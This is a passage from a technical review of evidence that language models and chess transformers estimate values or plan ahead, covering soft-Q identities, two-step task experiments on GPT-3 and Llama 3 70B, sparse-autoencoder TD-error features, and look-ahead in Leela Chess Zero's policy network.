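The ranking depended on the prompt. The recovered reward was higher for the preferred response in 76.9% of academic pairs when the instructions were for academic users, but in only 30.4% of the same pairs when the instructions were about entertainment. This flexibility may be useful in a judge, but log probabilities would be expected to change this way, because different instructions make different text probable.

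Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own recovered reward, and its average score on five maths benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one solved the problem concisely. Training a model to favour its most probable responses could have this effect whether or not its logits estimate future success.

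### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Rafailov and colleagues point out that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, which is the main reason the identity is weak evidence that language models learn value functions.

Any policy π is soft-optimal for the reward r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s), even though V is then zero everywhere and Q contains only the immediate reward. At the last token, Q equals r, so V = τ log Σ π(a|s) = τ log 1 = 0. One token earlier, Q is r + 0, so V is 0 again, and the same holds at every token back to the prompt.

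In the "New York" example, the probabilities could come from a table that counts which words follow "New" in old newspapers and has no information about anything beyond the next word. The identity still gives the table the same Q gaps, 1.25 and 1.95, as a model with the same probabilities that had planned a whole article. It also gives a soft Q-function to a network with random weights.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the general form. The rewards that make a policy soft-optimal are exactly those of the form

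r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γ × expected f(s′)

where f can be essentially any function of the state. This f is the soft value V, so whoever chooses f chooses the values. In text without discounting, f changes the total reward of complete responses to one prompt by the same amount, provided it is zero at the end. The probabilities can therefore rank complete responses, but they cannot show how much an unfinished one is worth.

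Even the gaps between Q-values depend on assuming that the agent's bonus for randomness is entropy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that assuming a different bonus changes the reward recovered from the same policy.

Li and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward exactly, even with perfect knowledge of the writers' policy, so their first theorem covers only comparisons. *LC-ERD* (2026) goes further and concludes from the same identity that a language model "implicitly constructs a reward function" during pretraining. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a researcher could calculate a reward from the logits even if the network never did.

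Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, derived the correspondence from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities. They proved that every set of token rewards corresponds to exactly one set of logits, and vice versa. Computing logits from rewards is the hard part of planning, because it requires working backwards from the end through every possible text. Li and colleagues' method instead computes rewards from logits, which takes one subtraction per token once V is known.

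Blondel and colleagues see their result as a reason to think that next-token predictors can plan ahead. It does show that predicting one token at a time doesn't prevent planning. If a model matched the best possible distribution over whole responses, each of its next-token probabilities would reflect everything that could follow. But the proof treats the logits as an unrestricted table with an entry for every possible text, and a real network may fall far short of that.

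### Fixing the reward in advance

Researchers can test the claim if they choose the reward before looking at the model's probabilities. They could give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, stop the model partway through many solutions, and let it finish each one many times. This would show how much each possible next token raises or lowers the success rate. If the Q gaps predicted these changes on new problems better than a simple measure of fluency did, the probabilities would contain information about delayed outcomes.

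Researchers could also change the task. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour can reveal its reward up to a constant if the agent pursues the same reward under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. A reward inferred from a model's choices in some environments should then predict its choices in a new one, whereas there is no reason to expect this of a reward that merely restates the old probabilities.

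Neither Rafailov et al. nor Li et al. ran such a test. The salary example has no measured outcome, and the RM-Bench labels were fixed in advance but apply only to complete responses.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight attempts at each of 33,000 maths problems so that the log ratio of a whole solution reflected whether its final answer was correct. They proved that the sum of the log ratios up to any step is then a soft Q for the model's own score of the finished solution, so the sum estimates correctness only as well as that score does.

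To test it, they used the step scores to choose the best of up to 64 solutions to new problems. This worked better than their version of an established method that labels each step by sampling completions from it, which takes 38.8 times as much computation. The result is good evidence that log ratios can carry information about success after a model is trained for that purpose, but much weaker evidence about ordinary language models. Choosing among finished solutions also does not directly test whether the score at an early step predicts success from that step.

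The training did not generally make the models better at solving problems themselves. Yuan and colleagues tried several training objectives, and the only one that improved the model's own answers produced the worst scorer.

Other researchers obtain values without relying on the identity. *Q-SFT* (2024) trains language models to learn Q-values through supervised fine-tuning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) mention the identity only as motivation in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, and measure value as the probability of a correct answer.

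## Learning a two-step task from the prompt: GPT-3 to Llama 3 70B

Output probabilities alone cannot show that a language model estimates delayed rewards. Another approach is to give the model a small game, describe each choice and its outcome in the prompt, and see how its later choices change. The model's weights stay fixed, so any learning must occur in its activations as it reads the prompt (in-context learning).

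### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and four co-authors introduced the two-step task in 2011, and it is now a standard game in psychology for telling model-free from model-based choices. In the version that researchers have given to language models, the player boards a spaceship to planet X or Y. The ship goes to the chosen planet 70% of the time and to the other planet the rest of the time. The flight earns nothing. On arrival, the player picks one of two aliens to trade with and gets either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure starts between 25% and 75% and then drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

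Trials where the ship goes to the wrong planet are the most informative. Suppose treasure is worth 1, all estimates start at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.5. The player boards the ship to X, lands on Y, and gets treasure from an alien there. A model-free learner credits the choices that came before the treasure. Its estimate for the ship to X rises to 0.75 and its estimate for the ship to Y stays at 0.5, so it tends to board the ship to X again.

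A model-based learner raises its estimate for the alien to 0.75, then works out the value of each ship from the flight probabilities:

Q(ship to X) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(ship to Y) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675

The treasure was on Y, so this learner switches to the ship that goes there more reliably. The two learners also differ when the ship goes to the wrong planet and the player gets junk.

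| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planet, treasure | Repeats its first choice | Repeats |
| Wrong planet, treasure | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual planet, junk | Switches | Switches |
| Wrong planet, junk | Switches | Repeats |

The model-free column describes a learner whose estimate for the first choice changes as soon as it gets a reward. A learner that passes values back one step at a time would behave differently. It expects landing on Y to be worth 0.5, and it is, so its estimate for the ship doesn't change. The treasure then raises only its estimate for the alien. The usual analysis therefore gives the model-free learner an eligibility trace, a record of recent choices that lets one reward update the estimates for all of them. As a result, the test can show whether a player takes the flight probabilities into account, but not whether it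 bootstraps.

People usually show a mixture of the two patterns. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares new models of human choices in this task with two older ones, a model-free TD learner and a hybrid that adds planning.

### GPT-3 and the models after it

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 play 200 games of 20 rounds each. GPT-3 became less likely to board the same ship again after finding treasure on the wrong planet, and more likely to after finding junk there. Both results match the model-based column, and Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 was using a model-based approach.

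But the wording of the game allows a simpler explanation. The ships have the same names as the planets, so a player can reproduce the whole model-based column by naming the planet where it last found treasure and avoiding the planet where it last found junk. The player can follow this rule without knowing the flight probabilities or estimating future reward. Researchers could rule out this explanation by giving the ships unrelated names, so that the player has to learn from experience where each one usually goes.

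Binz and Schulz warn that GPT-3's choices might change with the wording, and that standard psychology tasks may be too easy to reveal much. In the same experiments, small changes to several well-known reasoning puzzles led GPT-3 to give very different answers.

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024), in *CogBench*, extended the test to 35 models. They measured how model-based each one was by a regression that amounts to

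[P(repeat | usual planet, treasure) − P(repeat | usual planet, junk)] − [P(repeat | wrong planet, treasure) − P(repeat | wrong planet, junk)]

For example, a model-free player that repeats its first choice 80% of the time after treasure and 40% of the time after junk scores 0, because the planet doesn't affect how often it repeats the choice. A player that does the same, except that it repeats its choice 40% of the time after treasure and 80% of the time after junk when the ship goes to the wrong planet, scores 0.8.

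Larger models scored higher, but neither the amount of training data nor extra training on code made a clear difference. The proprietary models that could do the task scored at least as high as people, and GPT-4 scored much higher. The link with size is less certain because companies often keep the sizes of their models secret, so the analysis relied on estimates. The prompts also used the same names for ships and planets, so larger models may simply have followed the naming rule more consistently. Total treasure can't show whether they did, because model-free and model-based players earn the same on average in this game.

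Asking five models to break the problem into steps in writing before choosing raised their average score by 65%, and asking them to "take a step back" and identify the relevant principles first raised it by 119%. These gains are not evidence of planning or value estimates in the models' activations, because a model that writes out its reasoning can plan in the text.

Experiments on newer models have used simpler games, in which every choice is followed by a win or a loss. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 choose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward changed from time to time. The models almost always repeated a choice that had just won, but switched much less reliably after a loss. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that slightly older models switched even less often after losses. With the least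 random sampling settings, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 switched after only 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%.

These games cannot test for delayed-reward estimates, but they suggest a problem with rerunning the two-step task on current models. If a player nearly always repeats its first choice, its probabilities will be similar in all four rows of the table. Its score will then be close to 0, the same score *CogBench* would give a perfect model-free learner, whether or not the player has learned the flight probabilities.

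### A model-based pattern from model-free training

Even a clear pattern in the choices does not identify the algorithm that produced them. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next in its activations. They used advantage actor-critic, a model-free method that uses a critic to train a policy. The network played many short games of a modified two-step task, and its weights stayed fixed after training.

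In this version, each first action led to its usual second state 75% of the time. One second state, chosen at random before each game, gave a reward 90% of the time, and the other gave one 10% of the time. The trained network's choices fitted the model-based pattern perfectly. When the researchers withheld reward information from the network, it performed at chance.

The method used to train a network can therefore differ from the one the network uses to learn within a game. Similarly, a language model trained by next-token prediction could still do some form of reinforcement learning inside the prompt.

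But the network may not have been planning either. The probabilities of reaching each second state after each action were the same in every game, and only which second state was better changed. Training could have taught the network a fixed rule, which is to choose action 1 after a reward in the second state that action 1 usually leads to, or after no reward in the other one, and to choose action 2 otherwise. This rule produces the model-based column without using a map to compute values. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* acknowledges that other interpretations of the pattern are possible.

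### Llama 3 70B in a simpler version

Demircan and colleagues studied the activations of Llama 3 70B as well as its choices. They removed all chance from the task. Llama chooses Left or Right and sees either an apple or an orange, neither of which earns points. It then chooses Left or Right again and gets points, and the episode ends. In one example prompt, going right and then left earns 6 points, while going left and then right earns 9. There are only four routes, and the prompt lists the choices and points from every earlier episode.

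Llama 3 70B played 100 games of 30 episodes each. The researchers chose actions at random for the first seven episodes so that the prompt would contain a range of outcomes. The model then did significantly better than chance and often found the best route. The version with 8 billion parameters stayed at roughly chance level.

To find out how Llama was choosing, the researchers fitted three models to its choices. One was a Q-learner with a discount of 0.99. The second was a myopic learner, which was the same except that its discount was 0. The third predicted that Llama would repeat whatever actions were most common in the prompt. Their negative log-likelihoods, which are lower when a model gives the observed choices higher probabilities, were:

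| Model of Llama's choices | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2729 |
| Myopic learning | 2864 |
| Repetition | 5745 |

The myopic learner can learn which second choice is better, but it can't learn to prefer either first choice, because neither earns points immediately. So Q-learning's advantage over the myopic learner is evidence that later points influenced Llama's first choice. A statistical test across the 100 games also favoured Q-learning (p = 0.001).

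The advantage is small, though. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, the Q-learner gave each choice a typical probability of 0.55, and the myopic learner gave it 0.54. Guessing would give 0.50, so both learners leave most of Llama's behavior unexplained.

The repetition model was a weak comparison because it did worse than guessing. A version with an adjustable preference for repetition would have done at least as well as guessing, since that preference could be set to zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest giving the Q-learner a tendency to repeat actions, because pretrained language models often repeat themselves.

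The comparison also left out two important alternatives that use later rewards without bootstrapping. In a game with four fixed routes, a learner that averages the full returns after each first choice will come to prefer the best route. A planner that remembers which fruit each direction leads to and how many points follow will too. Either could outperform the myopic model.

After a reviewer suggested a simpler explanation, the researchers added a "look-up" model, which finds the highest-scoring episode so far and favours the action taken from the current state in that episode. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than this model too. But the look-up model ignores every other episode, so its worse fit isn't evidence against learning from full returns.

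### Finding a TD error with a sparse autoencoder

The case for TD learning in Llama therefore depends more on its activations. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, and each one passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. A single number often helps represent several unrelated things, so Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to separate them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe activations using as few ingredients as possible. Its first layer turns the activations, h, into a list of features, f, none of which can be negative. Its second layer tries to rebuild h from those features. If h̃ is the rebuilt version, training minimises

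‖h − h̃‖² + β(Σ f)²

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes using many features or large feature values. Suppose the activations are (3, 3) and the available features are the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations from 3 units of each of the first two patterns, but 3 units of the third give the same result with a smaller penalty. These features are often easier to interpret than the original activations.

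The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each block, using 18,000 sets of activations from the game. Some came from games in which the points or destinations changed halfway through, because such changes should cause large TD errors. For example, suppose a learner has learned that the apple leads to 9 points and the orange to 6, but Left now leads to the orange instead of the apple. When the orange appears, before the learner has received any points, its TD error is 0.99 × 6 − 0.99 × 9, or about −3, whereas a myopic learner's error would be 0.

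A feature in block 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learner's TD error, the highest of any feature. In the plotted example games, it jumped when the points or destinations changed, much as the TD error did. Other features tracked Q-values, and the correlations appeared gradually through the blocks.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. The researchers chose this feature because it had the highest correlation among up to a few dozen active features in each of 80 blocks. Their Q-learner also averaged the TD error over the last four steps, and they chose four because it fit both Llama's choices and its activations well. A correlation selected this way will usually be somewhat higher than it would be on new data.

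They then tested whether Llama used the feature. Before each choice, they replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, with this feature set to zero. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices became less like a Q-learner's. Its choices did not become less like a Q-learner's when the researchers instead zeroed the feature in that block that had the lowest correlation with TD errors. When they scaled the TD feature by −10 (their preprint calls this clamping), the features in later blocks became much less correlated with Q-values and TD errors.

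So the feature seems to matter for the task, and it affects other features that resemble values. But the control was not very demanding, because a feature that has little to do with TD errors may also have little to do with anything else in the game. A better comparison would be a feature that is just as active and responds to the points or the fruit, but not to TD errors.

A TD error also has a sign, which zeroing the feature does not test. Zeroing would also lower Llama's score if the feature represented, say, whether the last outcome was unusual. If the feature works as a TD error, artificially raising it after Llama goes left should make Llama more likely to go left in the next episode, and lowering it should make Llama less likely to.

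### Predicting another agent in a grid

For the second task, the researchers trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a goal in a five-by-five grid, where an agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 1 for reaching the goal. Llama read a record of each agent's moves and rewards and had to predict the agent's next move rather than choose its own.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew longer, and they were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Removing the rewards made no difference early on, while the agents were still exploring, but made the predictions worse later. Llama was therefore using the rewards as well as copying patterns of moves.

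The correlations were higher than in the first task. The researchers picked four features from four blocks in the second half of the network, each having a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD error. Zeroing all four clearly worsened Llama's predictions, but zeroing the least correlated features from the same blocks had very little effect.

These values belong to the agent in the record. Representing them helps Llama predict text, but this does not show Llama would use them to choose its own moves. The values are also hard to distinguish from distance to the goal. Once the agent has learned the best route, a move that reaches the goal has a value of 1, a move that leaves the agent one step away has a value of about 0, and each further step lowers the value by about 1. A feature that tracked only the number of steps left would therefore correlate strongly with Q-values, although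 it would not necessarily follow the agent's early mistakes.

The grid did help rule out the look-up model. In the five-by-five grid, the look-up model and Llama made very similar predictions, because every episode started in the same place and the agent ended up repeating one route. The researchers then used a seven-by-seven grid with a random starting square in each episode. The look-up model performed close to chance there, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. In squares that earlier episodes had passed through but not started from, Llama's probabilities matched those of the Q-learning agent.

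This is better evidence than the fit in the first task, because Llama had to combine information from different episodes. But a model could do that without bootstrapping, for instance by inferring the goal's location from the record and predicting moves towards it from any square.

### A graph without rewards

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 common nouns produced by a random walk on a network of 15 nodes, each named with a noun. The network had three tightly connected groups of five nodes, with only a few links between groups. Every node had four neighbours, so the highest possible accuracy at predicting the next noun was 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%.

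TD learning can still apply here, because it can predict future visits in the same way as future rewards. The successor representation, M(s, s′), is the expected number of visits to state s′ after starting from state s, with later visits discounted. It has its own TD update:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α(1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·))

Here s′ is the next state in the walk, and 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for state s and a 0 for every other state.

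An agent can calculate the value function V(s) from the successor representation by multiplying the expected visits to each state by the reward there and adding up the results. In the Start problem with a discount of 0.9, an agent that always goes Right has an M(Start, B) of 0.9. If B gives a reward of 10, V(Start) is 9. If the reward drops to 1, the agent can calculate the new value of 0.9 without relearning M.

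Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with the successor representation and with a table of the probabilities of moving directly from one node to another. The highest correlations were 0.62 for the successor representation and 0.49 for the table. Correlations reached 0.60 with the TD errors for learning the successor representation, but only 0.18 with a measure of how surprising each move was given the table's probabilities. From about block 20 on, a linear probe could also identify the nodes that connect different groups, although predicting the next noun doesn't require this information.

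The researchers then zeroed the feature in block 64 that was most correlated with these TD errors. Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and its later features became less like the successor representation. Features resembling TD errors recovered quickly in the following blocks.

This is good evidence that Llama represents which nodes are likely to come up over several future steps. It's weaker evidence that Llama learned this by TD updates. If T is the table of direct moves, then

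M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I stands for the starting state itself. A network that counted moves and then combined them over several steps would therefore end up with the same M. It could also get close to M by averaging which nouns appeared soon after each mention of a node, and a transformer can look back over its whole prompt to do this. The comparison with T shows that one-step counts alone are not enough, but it doesn't test these other ways of computing M.

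### Two other models

The same team repeated most of its analyses on Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B. The results for the grid and the graph were similar to Llama's. In the two-step task, both models did worse than Llama, and the Q-learner fitted their choices less well, but their features correlated with Q-values and TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did.

The repeats make it less likely that the features are peculiar to Llama. But models with similar features differed in how well they chose, so the correlations alone can explain little. Gemma and Qwen may have represented values but used them poorly, or the features may partly track something that all three models represent in any game with points. The published repeats cover choices and correlations, but not the zeroing experiments that might distinguish these explanations.

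### Attention layers that perform TD updates

A transformer can carry out TD learning while processing its input. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* by writing down weights that do it. Their transformer uses linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different parts of their input.

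Their transformer receives a record of n moves. Each entry contains a description of the state, φ(s), a description of the next state, φ(s′), and the reward, r. The value estimate for a state is w·φ(s), where w starts at zero. With the simplest choice of weights, each layer has the same effect as the update

w ← w + (1/n) Σ (r + γw·φ(s′) − w·φ(s)) φ(s)

where the sum runs over all the moves in the record. Each layer therefore performs one round of TD learning on the whole record, and the next layer starts from the improved estimates.

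A record of a single trip to the Right in the Start problem contains two moves, one from Start to B with no reward and one from B to the end with a reward of 10. With a discount of 0.9 and a separate entry in w for each state, the transformer's first layer gives B a value of 5 and leaves Start at 0. The second layer raises B to 7.5 and Start to 2.25, and the third raises them to 8.75 and 4.5. An ordinary TD learner reaches the same estimates after one, two and three trips. The transformer needs the record of only one trip because it can reuse that record in every layer.

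To test whether training would find this construction, the researchers also trained a three-layer linear transformer to estimate values in 4,000 randomly generated tasks. All of its weights were free to change, and the training did not require it to use TD updates on the record, but its weights came to match the construction closely, up to a scaling factor. This did not happen when the tasks varied too little, for example when every task had the same transition probabilities. The researchers report similar results for transformers with standard attention and for a simulated pole-balancing task.

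Their proof about training is more limited. For a single layer, and under certain assumptions about the tasks, they showed that once the weights enter a particular family that includes the TD solution, further training keeps them in it. They did not prove that training always brings the weights into that family.

The result makes TD learning inside Llama more plausible, but Llama was trained on ordinary text, while this transformer was trained with TD errors to output value estimates directly. Its input also listed states and rewards in a convenient format, and it never chose an action. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* also gives weights that implement several other learning algorithms, so the fact that attention layers can perform TD updates doesn't show that a language model would use TD learning rather than another method.

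In the construction, each layer can pass a reward back by only one step. If Llama works the same way, accurate values for states far from the reward should appear in later layers than accurate values for states next to it. Demircan and colleagues found that correlations with Q-values grow gradually through Llama's blocks, but they did not separate the states by their distance from the reward. A longer task, with five or six choices before any points, would make this difference easier to see.

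## Chess transformers: predicted move values and look-ahead without search

The networks in this section are transformers trained on chess, not language models, except for the last, which writes out games as text. They are relevant because the reward in chess comes late and a strong chess program can calculate each move's value and which moves should follow. Researchers can therefore compare a network's values and plans with ones known to be good, whereas in the two-step task they could only compare Llama's activations with a learner they had fitted to its choices.

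Chess programs usually choose moves by searching through many possible continuations and evaluating the positions they lead to. Most of the networks below choose moves without search, so any look-ahead has to happen in their activations.

### Copying values from a chess program

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a search program's ability a transformer could learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action values, which a single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce.

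Stockfish scores a move in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula turns the score into a chance of winning:

Q = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × score))

A move is worth 59% if it leaves the player the equivalent of one pawn ahead, and 75% if it leaves the player three pawns ahead. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the transformer to predict which bin a move's value falls into. The network gives each bin a probability, and its estimate of Q is the average of the bin values weighted by those probabilities. To play, a program estimates Q for every legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

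This network has a value function because its designers trained it to output one. It did not have to learn from delayed rewards, because each label already reflected the later consequences that Stockfish's search had found. The experiment tests whether a network can reproduce such values in new positions without searching.

The main test was 10,000 puzzles, each with one correct sequence of moves. To solve a puzzle, a player had to find every move. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in the training data, so memorization cannot explain the results. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament and rated the players by Elo, a scale on which a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 91%.

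| Player | Uses search | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 88.9% | 2025 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network | No | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network | No | 95.9% | 2418 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | Yes | 99.8% | 2711 |

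The largest transformer solved almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, solved using search. But it was still 412 Elo points weaker than the Stockfish engine that labelled its training data, so it would be expected to score only about 8.5% of the points in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether a larger network would close the gap.

In fast games on Lichess, the same transformer reached an Elo of 2895 against humans but only 2299 against bots. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also exploit mistakes more reliably. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder.

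The network has trouble finishing won games because of how the values were defined. A checkmate in three moves and a checkmate in five both count as 100%, so training doesn't teach the network to prefer the faster one. It can switch between winning plans without finishing any of them. A discount would have made the faster win worth more. The researchers instead let Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all had predicted values above 99%.

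The predicted values also worked less well in unfamiliar kinds of positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start, the 9-million-parameter network's rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539.

### Predicting values or imitating moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets on small networks. One network predicted action values. The second predicted state values, and a program tried each legal move and chose the one that left the opponent with the lowest value. The third predicted only which move Stockfish rated best. The Elo ratings in the table are relative to this third network.

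| Training target | Puzzles solved, same games | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

The networks trained to predict action values and state values performed equally well when each network trained on 40 million examples. Action values had a clear advantage when all three networks learned from the same games, but a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so it provides about 30 action values and only one state value.

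Imitating the best move was still worse. One likely reason is that this target discards information. If three moves have win probabilities of 60%, 59% and 5%, the label marks the first as correct and the other two as equally wrong. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on a full distribution over moves would close most of the gap.

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, gives some support to this idea. It learned to match how much a search had explored each move, and in the tournament it was about as strong as the largest value-predicting transformer. The two networks differ in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but a network can play at this level by choosing moves directly, without a program comparing the values of 30 alternatives.

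### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied a version of this policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own activations at every layer. The same layers also feed a value head that predicts the game's result, but the experiments measured the network's choice of move.

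In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4, giving checkmate on the third move (counting each player's turn as one move). If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent something about h4 before either piece has moved.

The researchers tested this by activation patching, which has three steps:

1. They make a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer works.
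2. They run the network on both boards and save its activations.
3. They run it on the original board again, but replace the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board.

If the network gives the correct move a lower probability, the replaced activations carried information that its choice depended on. To make the test more specific to look-ahead, the researchers chose changes that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on a much weaker network. A crude change, such as placing an enemy pawn where it attacks g6, would make the knight move worse for a reason that can be recognized without planning.

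They measured how much each patch lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1−p)). Patching the third move's destination, h4 in the example, lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other squares, leaving out the first move's destination and the altered square. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. The comparison favours the other squares because it uses the largest of the 61 effects in each puzzle.

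The square that mattered most also changed across layers, from the altered square in the early layers to the third move's destination and finally the first move's destination. One would expect this pattern if the network works out a later move and then uses it to choose the current one.

### How the information gets back to the present move

A transformer moves information between squares through attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of the 64 squares, which set how much information one square receives from the other. In one head, L12H12, the largest weight was often on the connection from the third move's destination to the first move's destination.

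Jenner and colleagues set this single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The log odds fell less in most puzzles when the single weight was removed, so the network probably has other ways to pass along the same information.

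They also found attention heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked information from leaving its destination square through the rook heads. This should stop the network from using what the rook would attack from there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. General damage to the network is therefore an unlikely explanation, because the effect depended on both the future square and the piece that would stand on it.

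Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's destination. It compares the activations on the first move's destination with those on every square and picks the best match. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The interventions show that the network also uses the information stored on the third move's destination square.

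None of these experiments looks for a value. They are evidence of look-ahead, which does not require stored values.

### Which puzzles, and how far ahead

The researchers selected the puzzles to make look-ahead likely. They began with 900,000 and removed those the weaker network could solve, those Leela got wrong, and those without a fairly obvious reply for the opponent. This left 22,500, or 2.5%. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. The selection also explains part of the probe's accuracy, because a future move is easier to predict when each side has one clearly best choice.

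In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted the puzzles by such patterns and extended the tests to longer lines. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the network's choice of move in most types of puzzle. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seemed close to the limit of its look-ahead. A probe could still predict that move better than chance, but much less accurately than earlier moves.

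Head L12H12 responded to certain patterns whether they occurred at moves one to three or moves three to five. It mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in other positions. Cruz took the reuse of the same heads as a sign of a general mechanism. The reuse could also mean that the network has learned a set of common tactical patterns and recognises them at different distances. Cruz acknowledged that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

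Probes could partly predict the opponent's moves, but patching activations on those moves' destination squares had little effect unless one of the player's own moves landed on the same square. This is puzzling because a planner's choice of move should depend on the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to need much computation, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse.

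To test whether more than one plan influences Leela's choice of move, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move of one plan often made the first move of the other more likely. Both plans therefore influence the choice, but this doesn't show that the network compares their values before its output. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so weakening one move tends to raise the other even if the network processes the two plans separately.

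### Correct solutions that the last layers override

A network may find a good plan but not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to the activations of earlier layers. This method, called the logit lens, shows which move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing. In many puzzles, including some checkmates in two, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output favoured a different one.

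With 15 layers to examine, some correct moves would turn up by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 puzzles of this kind, chosen by similar rules. As in the original tests, the third move's destination affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe could identify that destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Luck is unlikely to explain why the solution was still the top choice in 63.4% of the overridden puzzles just before the last feed-forward layer, the network's final processing step before the output stage.

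The overridden moves had something in common. In 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced it with a quiet move. To see whether later layers prefer safety in general, the researchers used an older version of Stockfish to score features such as king safety before and after each legal move m. They then calculated

preference = Σ π(m) × (score after m − score before)

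Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 0.3 to a move that reduces it by 30. The layer's preference for king safety is the probability-weighted average of these changes, 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers put more weight on avoiding threats to the model's own side.

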